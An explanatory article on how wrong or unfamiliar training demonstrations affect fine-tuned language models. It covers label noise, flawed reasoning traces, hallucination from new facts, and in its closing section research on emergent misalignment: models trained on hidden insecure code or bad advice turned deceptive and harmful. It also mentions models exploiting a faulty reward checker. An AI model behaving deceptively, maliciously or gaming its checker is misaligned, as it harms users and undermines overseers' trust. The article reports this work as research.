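Meta's researchers first tuned Llama 2 on public instruction data, but found that much third-party data lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. According to *Llama 2* (2023), results "notably improved" when they set aside millions of third-party examples and used fewer, better ones from writers they hired through vendors. They stopped after collecting 27,540 of these examples. The paper gives no scores for this comparison.

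The two sets of data differed in their questions and topics as well as in the quality of their answers, because in the examples Meta published, the writer composed both the prompt and the answer. The researchers also found that data from different vendors could produce models that performed markedly differently. One vendor's writers may have made more mistakes, but they may also have chosen easier prompts or written shorter answers.

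The researchers then compared human-written answers with the tuned model's answers on 180 examples. The model's answers were often about as good, so the researchers shifted effort from writing demonstrations to preference comparisons, and eventually collected more than a million. A model can therefore reach the point where a careless demonstration is worse than what the model would have written on its own, but this comparison doesn't measure how much harm bad demonstrations had done.

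In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowdworkers tended to prefer the model's answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which was tuned on 52,000 examples that another model had written.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the effect of data quality by training a model smaller than its main one on two different sets of 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, one filtered for quality and one unfiltered. ChatGPT graded the resulting models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered data scored 0.5 points higher.

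The filters favoured popular questions and kept only top answers with a score of at least 10 from the site's users. They removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. The two sets therefore differed in their prompts, length and style, and nobody checked whether the answers were right. The half-point gap is the combined effect of all these differences, as judged by a model that may score long, impersonal answers higher.

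### Swapping in wrong answers

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which researchers kept the prompts but made 20%, 30% or 40% of the training answers wrong. They swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" on reviews, replaced answers to questions about a passage with random answers from elsewhere in the data, and replaced French translations of English text with unrelated French sentences. They used three models that are small or old by current standards: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion).

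| Task and measure | Model | No errors added | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama 2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions (word overlap with the right answer) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama 2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
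| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama 2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Wrong answers greatly reduced performance on the first two tasks, but lowered the scores of the two better translation models by only about two points. Some of the figures are unreliable. Llama 2's score on questions fell to 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but rose to 73.9 with 40%. More errors should not help, so chance must cause large differences between runs. The researchers report repeating the training for only one of these settings.

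Randomly swapped answers are also unlike the errors people make. Asked which country has the most people, a writer with outdated knowledge would answer "China", whereas a random swap might produce "in 1954". The paper cites earlier research in which BERT was robust to artificial label errors but performed much worse with realistic errors that depended on the text. Tests with swapped answers could therefore underestimate the harm from plausible mistakes.

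### Clean answers to messy prompts

The same researchers added typing and grammar errors, but only to the inputs. Even when 40% of the examples had such errors, no score fell by more than about two points, and several rose slightly.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in up to 100% of the instructions in a set of 122,806 examples. Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.1% on MMLU after training on the original instructions and 78.6% after training with every instruction damaged. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 82.3% and 82.0% respectively.

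These results don't mean that writers can be careless, because the answers stayed intact and the models still had good text to imitate. The text that an instruction referred to also stayed intact, so a model could often work out the task from that alone. MMLU is also a poor test of what models learn from SFT. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.3% on it both before any tuning and after tuning on the original data, so there was no gain for damaged data to reduce.

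Neither project put typing errors into the demonstrations themselves. SFT would train a model to reproduce those, at least if they were common.

### Wrong solutions that still teach

Models can learn mathematics from solutions that end in the wrong answer. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) collected up to three kinds of solution to the problems in a training set. People wrote the first kind, which was correct, and Gemma 2 27B wrote the others, which the researchers sorted by whether the final answer was right. They fine-tuned smaller models on each kind. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Gemma 2 2B got right.

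| Test | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answer | Model solutions, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | none available | 36 | 16 |

Models trained on wrong solutions written by a model scored higher than those trained on correct solutions written by people, on all three tests that allow the comparison. But the human solutions were also less familiar to the model being trained, which is itself a disadvantage. When Gemma 2 27B paraphrased the human solutions to MATH, the trained model's score rose from 17% to 20%.

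The last two columns are a better guide to the effect of errors, because the same model wrote both kinds of solution. The drop in score ranges from zero on GSM8K to 20 points on Countdown. Small differences may be due to chance, especially since each figure is the best score reached during training and the GSM8K comparison used only 594 examples of each kind.

The final answer is a poor measure of how bad a solution is. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, such as a slip in arithmetic, while four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One solution to a counting problem counted some cases twice and reached the correct total by luck.

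They therefore also had Gemma write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer. The model's score on MATH fell from 23% when the training data contained none of these wrong solutions to 18% when a quarter of the data was wrong solutions, 14% at half, 12% at three-quarters and 8% when the data contained nothing else. The model scored 12% without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning it only on wrong solutions lowered its score.

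Newer models give similar results on a larger scale. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They trained several models on the 22,222 solutions with right answers, and separate copies of those models on the 25,778 with wrong answers. On mathematics tests, the copies trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as the others.

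When tested on the training problems, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 36.4% of them after training on right solutions and 34.6% after training on wrong ones, up from about 13% before training. The model trained on wrong solutions had evidently learned how to work through a problem rather than memorised the wrong answers.

The wrong solutions came from harder problems on average than the right ones, because problems that Qwen3-4B always solved appear only among the right solutions and those it never solved appear only among the wrong ones. The harder problems may have offset some of the effect of the errors.

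In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all 1,000 collected solutions scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 43.3% for one trained on only the 421 that reached the right answer. Removing the wrong answers had mostly removed long solutions to difficult problems, which may explain the lower score. But the full set was also more than twice as large, and the difference in scores is only two of the competition's 30 problems.

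*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that training on long solutions with wrong answers lowered a model's accuracy by only 3.2%. In reading comprehension, however, *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B did best after training only on reasoning that led to correct answers, worse with all the reasoning, and worst with only the reasoning that led to wrong answers. One possible reason is that mistakes in reading comprehension are often misreadings of the passage, and reading the passage correctly is the skill the model is supposed to learn.

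### Tracing a model's mistakes to its training data

A model that solves problems well can still repeat false claims. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, tuned a Mistral model to advise students who want to study abroad. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro generated all 2,274 training conversations, and nobody had checked their facts.

On 50 new prompts, the tuned model's answers resembled Gemini's more closely than the original model's did. But another language model, comparing the answers blind, picked the original's on 46% of prompts and the tuned model's on 18%. Hosen then checked the most sensitive disagreements against official sources and found four confident errors by the tuned model. The original model made none on those prompts.

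Each of the four had a counterpart in the training data. For example, the tuned model wrote that international students in Australia qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after six months. They generally don't qualify at all, and their visa requires private cover. The model had learned the false idea from a training answer, which stated that they may qualify after 12 months.

Such errors were common. In a random sample of 40 training answers, a language model that checked claims against outside sources found clear errors in 11 and less certain errors in another 5. Hosen acknowledges that the sample is small and had only one judge. The match also doesn't prove that the training answers caused the model's errors. To test this, Hosen suggests using prompts for which the related training answers are correct. If the fine-tuned model does no worse than the original on those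 prompts, the bad data caused the errors, not the fine-tuning itself.

Hosen's result is consistent with the findings about mathematics because the tests measure different things. A false claim about Medicare is wrong every time a student asks about it, whereas a slip in one mathematics problem doesn't affect the answer to a new problem.

### Scattered errors and shared ones

How well random errors cancel out depends on the error rate and on the number of similar examples. Suppose a model classifies a review by, in effect, taking a vote among the n most similar reviews in its training data, and each label has an independent chance e of being wrong. For odd n, the vote goes wrong with probability

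Σ C(n, k) · eᵏ · (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviews out of n.

| Share of wrong labels | Vote among 5 goes wrong | Vote among 25 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | less than 1% |
| 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

This helps explain why the damage accelerates as the error rate rises, although networks don't literally vote. Qwen2 misclassified 9%, 18% and 42% of reviews at these three error rates. Translation may have suffered less because the wrong translations were unrelated sentences that rarely repeated, so no single one competed with the right translation, whereas a review has only one possible wrong label. That can't be the whole explanation, since the random answers to questions also varied and did much more harm.

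Zhang and colleagues trained chess models that outplayed the people they learned from. They also give a theoretical proof that a model can surpass a single expert if the expert's mistakes are uniformly random and the model samples at low temperature. But choosing the most common answer can't correct an error that similar examples share. Hosen's data contained such errors because its templates combined universities and degrees at random, and Gemini then described how to apply for programmes that don't exist.

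### Slips and broken arguments

Some errors leave the rest of a demonstration usable. Suppose the prompt asks for the total price of 12 tickets at $4 each plus a $5 fee. One writer puts "12 × 4 = 46, and 48 + 5 = 53," which still reaches the correct total. Another puts "12 × 4 = 46, and 46 + 5 = 51," which carries the same mistake into the total.

*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024) compares local errors with errors that affect later steps in artificial step-by-step calculations. Even many local errors did little harm to model performance, but errors that affected later steps did much more. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also reports no significant drop in performance for Qwen3-4B when researchers corrupted 5–20% of the reasoning steps in its training data.

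The effect of demonstrations with correct final answers but wrong reasoning is less clear. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found that small models trained on such examples could still answer well, although their own reasoning was often wrong. In another of its comparisons, incorrect reasoning in the examples made the final answers worse too.

An ordinary demonstration also teaches several things. An answer that gives the wrong date for a treaty still shows the model how to address the question, organise an explanation and end it. Those habits would mostly determine the model's score on a test of helpfulness, while a test of facts about treaties would detect the mistake. Two developers who each used one of these tests on the same tuned model could reach opposite conclusions about whether the error mattered.

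### How many errors, and how often

The share of wrong answers that a model can tolerate varies. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the examples were correct, and the rest were either obviously or subtly wrong. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply as the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. This differs greatly from the steady decline that Chandra and colleagues found.

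What smaller shares of wrong data do is unclear, because the paper contradicts itself. Its abstract states that 10–25% wrong data dramatically lowers performance, while its results section calls the effect insignificant. There is also no model tuned on entirely correct data. The researchers used the original GPT-4o as the 100% point on their graphs, so any drop between that point and 90% could come from fine-tuning itself. (They also tested whether the models became harmful outside these subjects, which is a separate question.)

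The effect of a given share of wrong demonstrations also depends on how much good data there is. When Yu and colleagues trained a small model on 512 correct solutions, adding 2,560 wrong ones raised its average score from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. A developer with few examples of step-by-step reasoning may therefore gain more from adding flawed ones than a developer with many.

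Very few examples can be enough to establish a habit. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%, so 30 examples that share a fault might do comparable harm, even though they would make up only 3% of the data.

The number of passes through the data also matters. According to research cited in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, networks learn the clean patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. Ouyang, T and Jin made one pass through their data, *Llama 2* reports two, and Zhou and colleagues made 15 and chose among versions of the model from the fifth to the tenth pass. The same mistake could therefore have very different effects in these projects.

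### What the model could already do

Wrong demonstrations do less harm when the model already has the skill and only needs to learn to use it. Yu and colleagues' models could solve some of the training problems before fine-tuning. Chandra and colleagues' models started at 0% on Countdown without examples in the prompt, and they scored about 20 points higher after training on correct solutions than on wrong ones. Correctness probably matters most for specialist subjects, where the model knows least.

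Size alone doesn't predict the damage. With 40% of review labels wrong, Qwen2 lost 37 points while the smaller GPT-2 lost 16.

A strong model also has more accuracy to lose. The original GPT-4o answered 96–100% of Ouyang, T and Jin's questions correctly and beat nearly all the tuned versions. If a model already answers 97% of prompts correctly, demonstrations that are 90% correct are a poor source of facts, even if they would improve a weaker model. They may still be useful for teaching tone or format.

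### What later training can undo

Most of these experiments stop after SFT, so they don't measure how much of the lost performance reinforcement learning could recover. Chandra and colleagues leave that question for future research. Other methods, such as iterative label refinement, are meant to correct the demonstrations themselves.

Reinforcement learning can repair the damage only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the writers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), training collapsed when a faulty checker always accepted wrong answers that met a rule involving the word "python". When the checker accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but partly recovered, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the fault and learned almost normally. These errors were in the checker, not in demonstrations, but the same could happen with people. If writers and reviewers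 both wrongly believe that eggs cook faster in the mountains, preference comparisons will reward the model for repeating the mistake.

### Using reviewers' corrections as an experiment

None of these studies varies the quality of answers that people wrote naturally while keeping the prompts the same. Meta's papers use human-written answers but also change the prompts. The controlled experiments keep the prompts the same, or nearly the same, but use deliberately added errors or model-written solutions. *Shape of Thought* includes human solutions, but all of them were supposed to be correct.

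Developers may already have suitable data in their reviewers' corrections. Suppose reviewers fixed factual mistakes in 2,000 of 10,000 answers. The developer could train one model on the original drafts and another on the corrected versions. Both sets would have the same prompts and writers, and the mistakes would be ones the writers actually made.

Reviewers often polish the wording too, so the developer should restore only the factual mistakes and keep the other edits. To test whether the pattern of errors matters, the developer could train two more models, one on data with 500 mistakes restored across many topics and the other on data with 500 restored on a single topic. Mistakes that the reviewers missed would remain in every version, so the comparison would probably understate how much wrong answers lower performance.

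## Can a correct demonstration teach a model to make things up?

Even a correct demonstration can teach a model to make things up if it contains a fact the model hasn't learned. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk, which the technology news site The Decoder summarised.

Schulman compared the knowledge in a base model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that turns the graph into answers. Suppose a demonstration gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction, a fact already in the graph. The model then learns to answer from the graph. Another demonstration correctly gives *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If that fact is missing from the graph, training still teaches the model to give an answer it has no basis for. After many such examples, the model may learn to state specifics whether or not the graph supports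 them.

A writer can also cause the opposite problem by answering "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered. Training then rewards the model for withholding the answer. Writers can't reliably avoid either problem, because they don't know which questions the model can answer.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out the argument in more detail and limits it to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. The argument doesn't apply when the user supplies a text to summarise or asks for a story. Goldberg also notes that the model might only memorise the new fact, which would be harmless, but it might instead generalise and learn to make things up.

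### Guessing in a confident tone

Leo Gao had described the same mismatch in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Let h be something the writer knows and the model doesn't. The model that best imitates the writer gives answer y to prompt x with probability

p(y | x) = Σ p(h | x) · p(y | x, h)

In effect, the model picks a value of h at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each value, and then answers as if it had looked the value up.

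Suppose users ask when various town libraries opened, and the writers look up every date. For a library it has learned nothing about, the model assigns equal probability to 50 possible opening years. It minimizes its loss by giving each year 2% of the time, in the writers' confident tone, so 98% of these answers are wrong. If the writers instead answered "I don't know" to a random 30% of the questions, the model would give that answer 30% of the time, even for libraries whose dates it had learned.

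One reader objects in a comment under Goldberg's essay that InstructGPT's supervised model made things up less often than GPT-3 did. But Ouyang and colleagues measured this on tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the necessary facts, and the argument doesn't cover such tasks. Another reader asks why a model whose weights can all change wouldn't learn the new fact, as it learns facts in its original training.

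### New facts are slow to learn

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions generated from a database. They first collected 170 answers to each question from the base model, using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as "unknown" if none of the answers was right, "weakly known" if only randomly sampled answers were ever right, "maybe known" if the model's most probable answer was right with only some prompts, and "highly known" if it was right with every prompt.

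They varied the share of unknown facts in the training data from 0% to 100%, keeping the number of examples constant. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test score usually peaked after 5–10 passes through the data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts. Removing those facts made almost no difference to the peak. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and the unknown facts had clearly lowered its test score. The table shows the percentage of test questions that models trained on a single category answered correctly.

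| Training facts | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

A model that had memorised only unknown facts got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong. None of these questions had appeared in its training data.

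Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the test accuracy well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for that mixture fell by the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from training, though by less.

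Developers usually make far fewer than 50 passes, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Most of that damage was to facts the model already knew, but Schulman also worried about questions it could never answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested such questions more directly with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They reasoned that a model that can't work out the right answers to unfamiliar training questions can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer usually goes with them. It should then give that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

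Two models were trained on multiple-choice questions, some of them unfamiliar. The correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for the first model and were always B or C for the second. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's guesses approached an even spread over the four options, and the second's approached half B and half C.

The researchers also trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it said so more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained to say "I don't know" just as often, but to random questions, and how often it said so in the test didn't depend on how familiar the questions were.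 This is good evidence for Schulman's argument, although the answers were short and the model is now old.

### Training on text that people wrote

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 prompts from the public OpenAssistant collection, each paired with the best human-written answer. They then used software to check the claims in biographies the model wrote. The base model, with five examples in its prompt, got 53.1% of claims right, compared with 44.7% after SFT.

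The tuned model also wrote more. Correct claims per biography rose from 15.3 to 21.1, while wrong ones rose from 13.5 to 26.8. Learning to write in more detail could therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy, and mistakes in the human answers could also have contributed.

A second tuned model makes a better comparison. Lin and colleagues trained it with the base model's own answers to factual prompts in place of the human ones. It got 49.5% of claims right, with almost as many correct claims (19.9) as the first model and far fewer wrong ones (19.5). An automatic judge rated the two models about equally helpful. However, the replacement raised accuracy by 2.8 points on a second set of factual prompts and lowered it by 0.2 points on a third.

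*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared Wikipedia text with models' own writing as training data, keeping the number of claims equal. Some training sets included only claims that a probe predicted were true. The probe was a small classifier that read the model's internal activations while the model processed a claim. The table shows the percentage of correct claims when the trained models explained medical terms.

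| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 64.1 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| Model's own, claims chosen at random | 41.1 | 47.9 | 41.2 |
| Model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 60.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
| Model's own, filtered by the probe | 68.8 | 60.7 | 65.1 |

Removing true but apparently unfamiliar claims from the Wikipedia text improved all three models. But without any filter, the model's own writing was a worse source than Wikipedia for two of the three, so familiarity does not make up for inaccuracy. A language model had split the Wikipedia passages into claims and joined the selected claims back together, so the passages were not quite human demonstrations.

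### How strong is the effect in newer models?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the short-question experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. When half the training facts were new, the smallest model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. Training only on known facts left it at 96%. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models lost 11–12 points on these facts and 18–19 points on facts they had known less securely.

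The effect was weaker with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples written by another model, the smallest model's accuracy on known facts was 79.5%, compared with 82.0% before training and a peak of 86.9% across the runs.

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss to interference between similar names. They taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes for names. Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by no more than 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 facts, names that mixed realistic parts with codes caused intermediate losses. The researchers argue that the codes should have done as much harm as the realistic names if the model had simply learned to answer without grounds.

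That is a good explanation of why models lose old facts, but it doesn't refute Schulman, because the same model can also invent answers to questions it was never able to answer. Kang and colleagues tested for this, but the experiment didn't measure it.

Damage can also appear after only a few passes. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models for three passes on facts about fictional people, such as their universities and birth years. They had taught the models some of these facts beforehand. When every training fact of one type was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. A few new facts did much more harm if the training data contained no known facts of the same type.

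The damage spread mainly through similar wording. Scores fell by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Most of these results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though Dang and colleagues checked the main ones on models with up to 32 billion.

The effect is therefore real in models from 2024 and 2025, but the losses range from a few points to very large, depending on the data and the length of training. None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026. Such models already contain many more facts, so a demonstration about general knowledge is less likely to include one they lack.

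### What a fact-check can't catch

Suppose a toxicologist writes an answer about a rare antidote and gives the dose from a recent guideline. A reviewer checks the answer against the guideline and approves it, and an audit also counts it as correct. If the base model was never trained on the guideline, the demonstration still teaches it to state a precise dose without grounds. The same answer would be a good target for a model that was trained on the guideline.

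Fact-checking would not reveal the problem, because a correct answer can still be new to the model. For the same reason, an answer approved for one base model may not be suitable for the next. Most of the risk comes from specialist content, since developers hire specialists for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. Such content may also include Dang and colleagues' worst case, a small group of similar questions whose answers are all new to the model. Recent events, local customs and a company's internal documents pose the same risk.

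### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to test what the base model knows and leave out unknown facts. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, this prevented most of the damage late in training without lowering the best score. They report that Meta also aligned Llama 3's instruction examples with what the model already knew. But testing takes a lot of computation, at 170 answers per question, and a long demonstration would need a separate test for each claim. The filter can also be too strict, since training on "maybe known" facts worked better than training only on highly known ones. And if the filter removes most of the specialist answers, the model gets little practice with specialist questions.

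Another option is to rewrite the answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set where half the facts were unknown. At the best stopping point, the results on all test questions were:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

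The model avoided about five wrong answers for every right one it lost. That is a good trade for medical doses, but perhaps not for film trivia. In a longer answer, an editor can remove only the details that are unfamiliar to the model. The toxicologist's answer could still explain what the antidote does and tell the reader where to find the dose. However, if the developer later uses the edited answer to train a model that can already give the correct dose, that model will learn to withhold it.

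Supplying the source in the prompt lets the demonstration keep the detail. If the prompt includes the guideline, the model learns to take the dose from a text instead of guessing, and Goldberg considers supervised training very effective for such tasks. Schulman also recommended having models retrieve and cite sources. The finished assistant must then be able to find sources too, and some demonstrations should show what to do when a source lacks the answer. Gao objects that writers rely on more information than anyone can put in a prompt. If something is missing, the model guesses and gives no sign of it.

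Finally, later training can reward admitted uncertainty. Schulman's view was that demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt, but that it needs reinforcement learning to learn when. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering is worth more than declining when

2p − 3(1 − p) > 0

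which means when p is above 60%. Their model learned to decline unfamiliar questions. When declining also scored −3, it guessed instead. Goldberg adds that a model that never says "I don't know" can't receive a reward for it, so developers may need some demonstrations of it first, and that the model may then overuse the phrase.

The reward has to be accurate as well. Ordinary preference training made Lin and colleagues' model less accurate, raising wrong claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0, because it favoured long, detailed answers. Reward models can also overrate claims about unfamiliar topics. Kang and colleagues reduced this problem by training the reward model on graded answers from the same base model, so that answers on unfamiliar topics mostly had low grades. With this reward model, 64% of the claims in biographies were true, compared with 53% when the reward model was trained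 on GPT-3.5's answers and 47% with SFT alone.

If the developer wants the model to learn new facts, changes to SFT can protect the ones it already knows. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for diverging from an earlier copy's predictions. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned new facts almost as well. Dang and colleagues put known facts at the end of training, and when these made up 20% of the data, accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained only on known facts. Neither method teaches a model to admit that it doesn't know something, so a developer would still need demonstrations or rewards for that.

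## Can wrong answers change a model's behaviour outside the task?

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as unsafe code, can make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on wrong answers can change its behaviour outside the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks in which users asked for ordinary code and the answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment.

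The team also trained two control models, and neither became broadly misaligned. One learned from secure code for the same tasks. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The second result means the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the answer implies bad intentions, as it does when a user asks for working code and gets a hidden fault.

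A later result casts some doubt on the second control. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and worded the test questions like the training prompts, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. With GPT-4o, only 0.3% were.

### Wrong advice and the "toxic persona"

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions in eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. It also wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong sets of answers for each domain. Copies of GPT-4o trained on wrong answers became misaligned in every domain, while copies trained on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting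 a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

The researchers then analysed the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate patterns called features. They picked out the features that had become more active after training on wrong answers, and strengthened or weakened them one at a time. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes other features that protect against this misalignment but have little power to cause it.

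### What kind of author would write this?

These findings support an explanation based on authorship. A base model learns from text by many kinds of people, and it predicts that text better if it uses clues about who is writing. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes some of the resulting personas as helpful and honest, and others as "careless or misleading". Training on bad advice can lower the loss by strengthening a persona that gives such advice, and the model then takes on that persona's other habits too.

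A simplified calculation shows what this predicts. Suppose all the demonstrations come from one author, who is either honest and wrong 5% of the time or malicious and wrong 90% of the time. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds of a malicious author by 0.9/0.05 = 18, and each right answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.105. If a share s of the answers is wrong, more data makes the malicious author more likely only when

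s · ln 18 + (1 − s) · ln 0.105 > 0

which means when s is above about 44%. If the mistakes are so strange that an honest author would make one in only 10,000 answers, the threshold falls to about 20%.

Networks don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it explains why a mistake's plausibility could matter as much as its frequency. An honest writer might well mistakenly believe that eggs cook faster in the mountains, but few honest writers would tell someone to pour water on burning oil. On this account, ordinary mistakes among mostly good answers should not make a model malicious. They might still strengthen a careless persona, which would make the model less accurate on other subjects, and a test for malice could miss that.

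### Is there a safe share of wrong answers?

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin looked for a threshold. They tested their GPT-4o models on coding, finance, health and law, and also asked the models questions from the earlier experiments on emergent misalignment. A language model scored the answers to those questions from 1 (good) to 5 (evil). The table shows how often answers scored 4 or 5, and how many of about 100 finance answers a judge rated excellent.

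| Wrong answers in training | Excellent finance answers (obvious errors) | Evil answers, finance: obvious / subtle errors | Evil answers, law: obvious / subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4o) | 89 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 16 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 25% | 14 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 50% | 17 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 75% | 6 | 9.5% / 5.0% | 2.3% / 0% |
| 90% | 2 | 22.5% / 38.9% | 29.7% / 46.5% |

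The number of excellent finance answers fell sharply when 10% of the training answers were wrong, though the judge rated almost all the others good. But the number hardly changed between 10% and 50%. If the wrong answers had caused the drop, more of them should have made it worse. Fine-tuning itself is a likelier cause, perhaps because the training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's own.

Ouyang, T and Jin's tables don't support their conclusion that performance and alignment can worsen tenfold or more once over 10–25% of the data is bad. With 10% and 25% bad data, the finance, health and law tests recorded one dangerous answer in about 1,000. No finance, law or coding model gave an evil answer until more than half its training data was wrong, and the coding models gave none even at 90%. The corresponding health results are missing because the paper prints the finance table again in their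 place.

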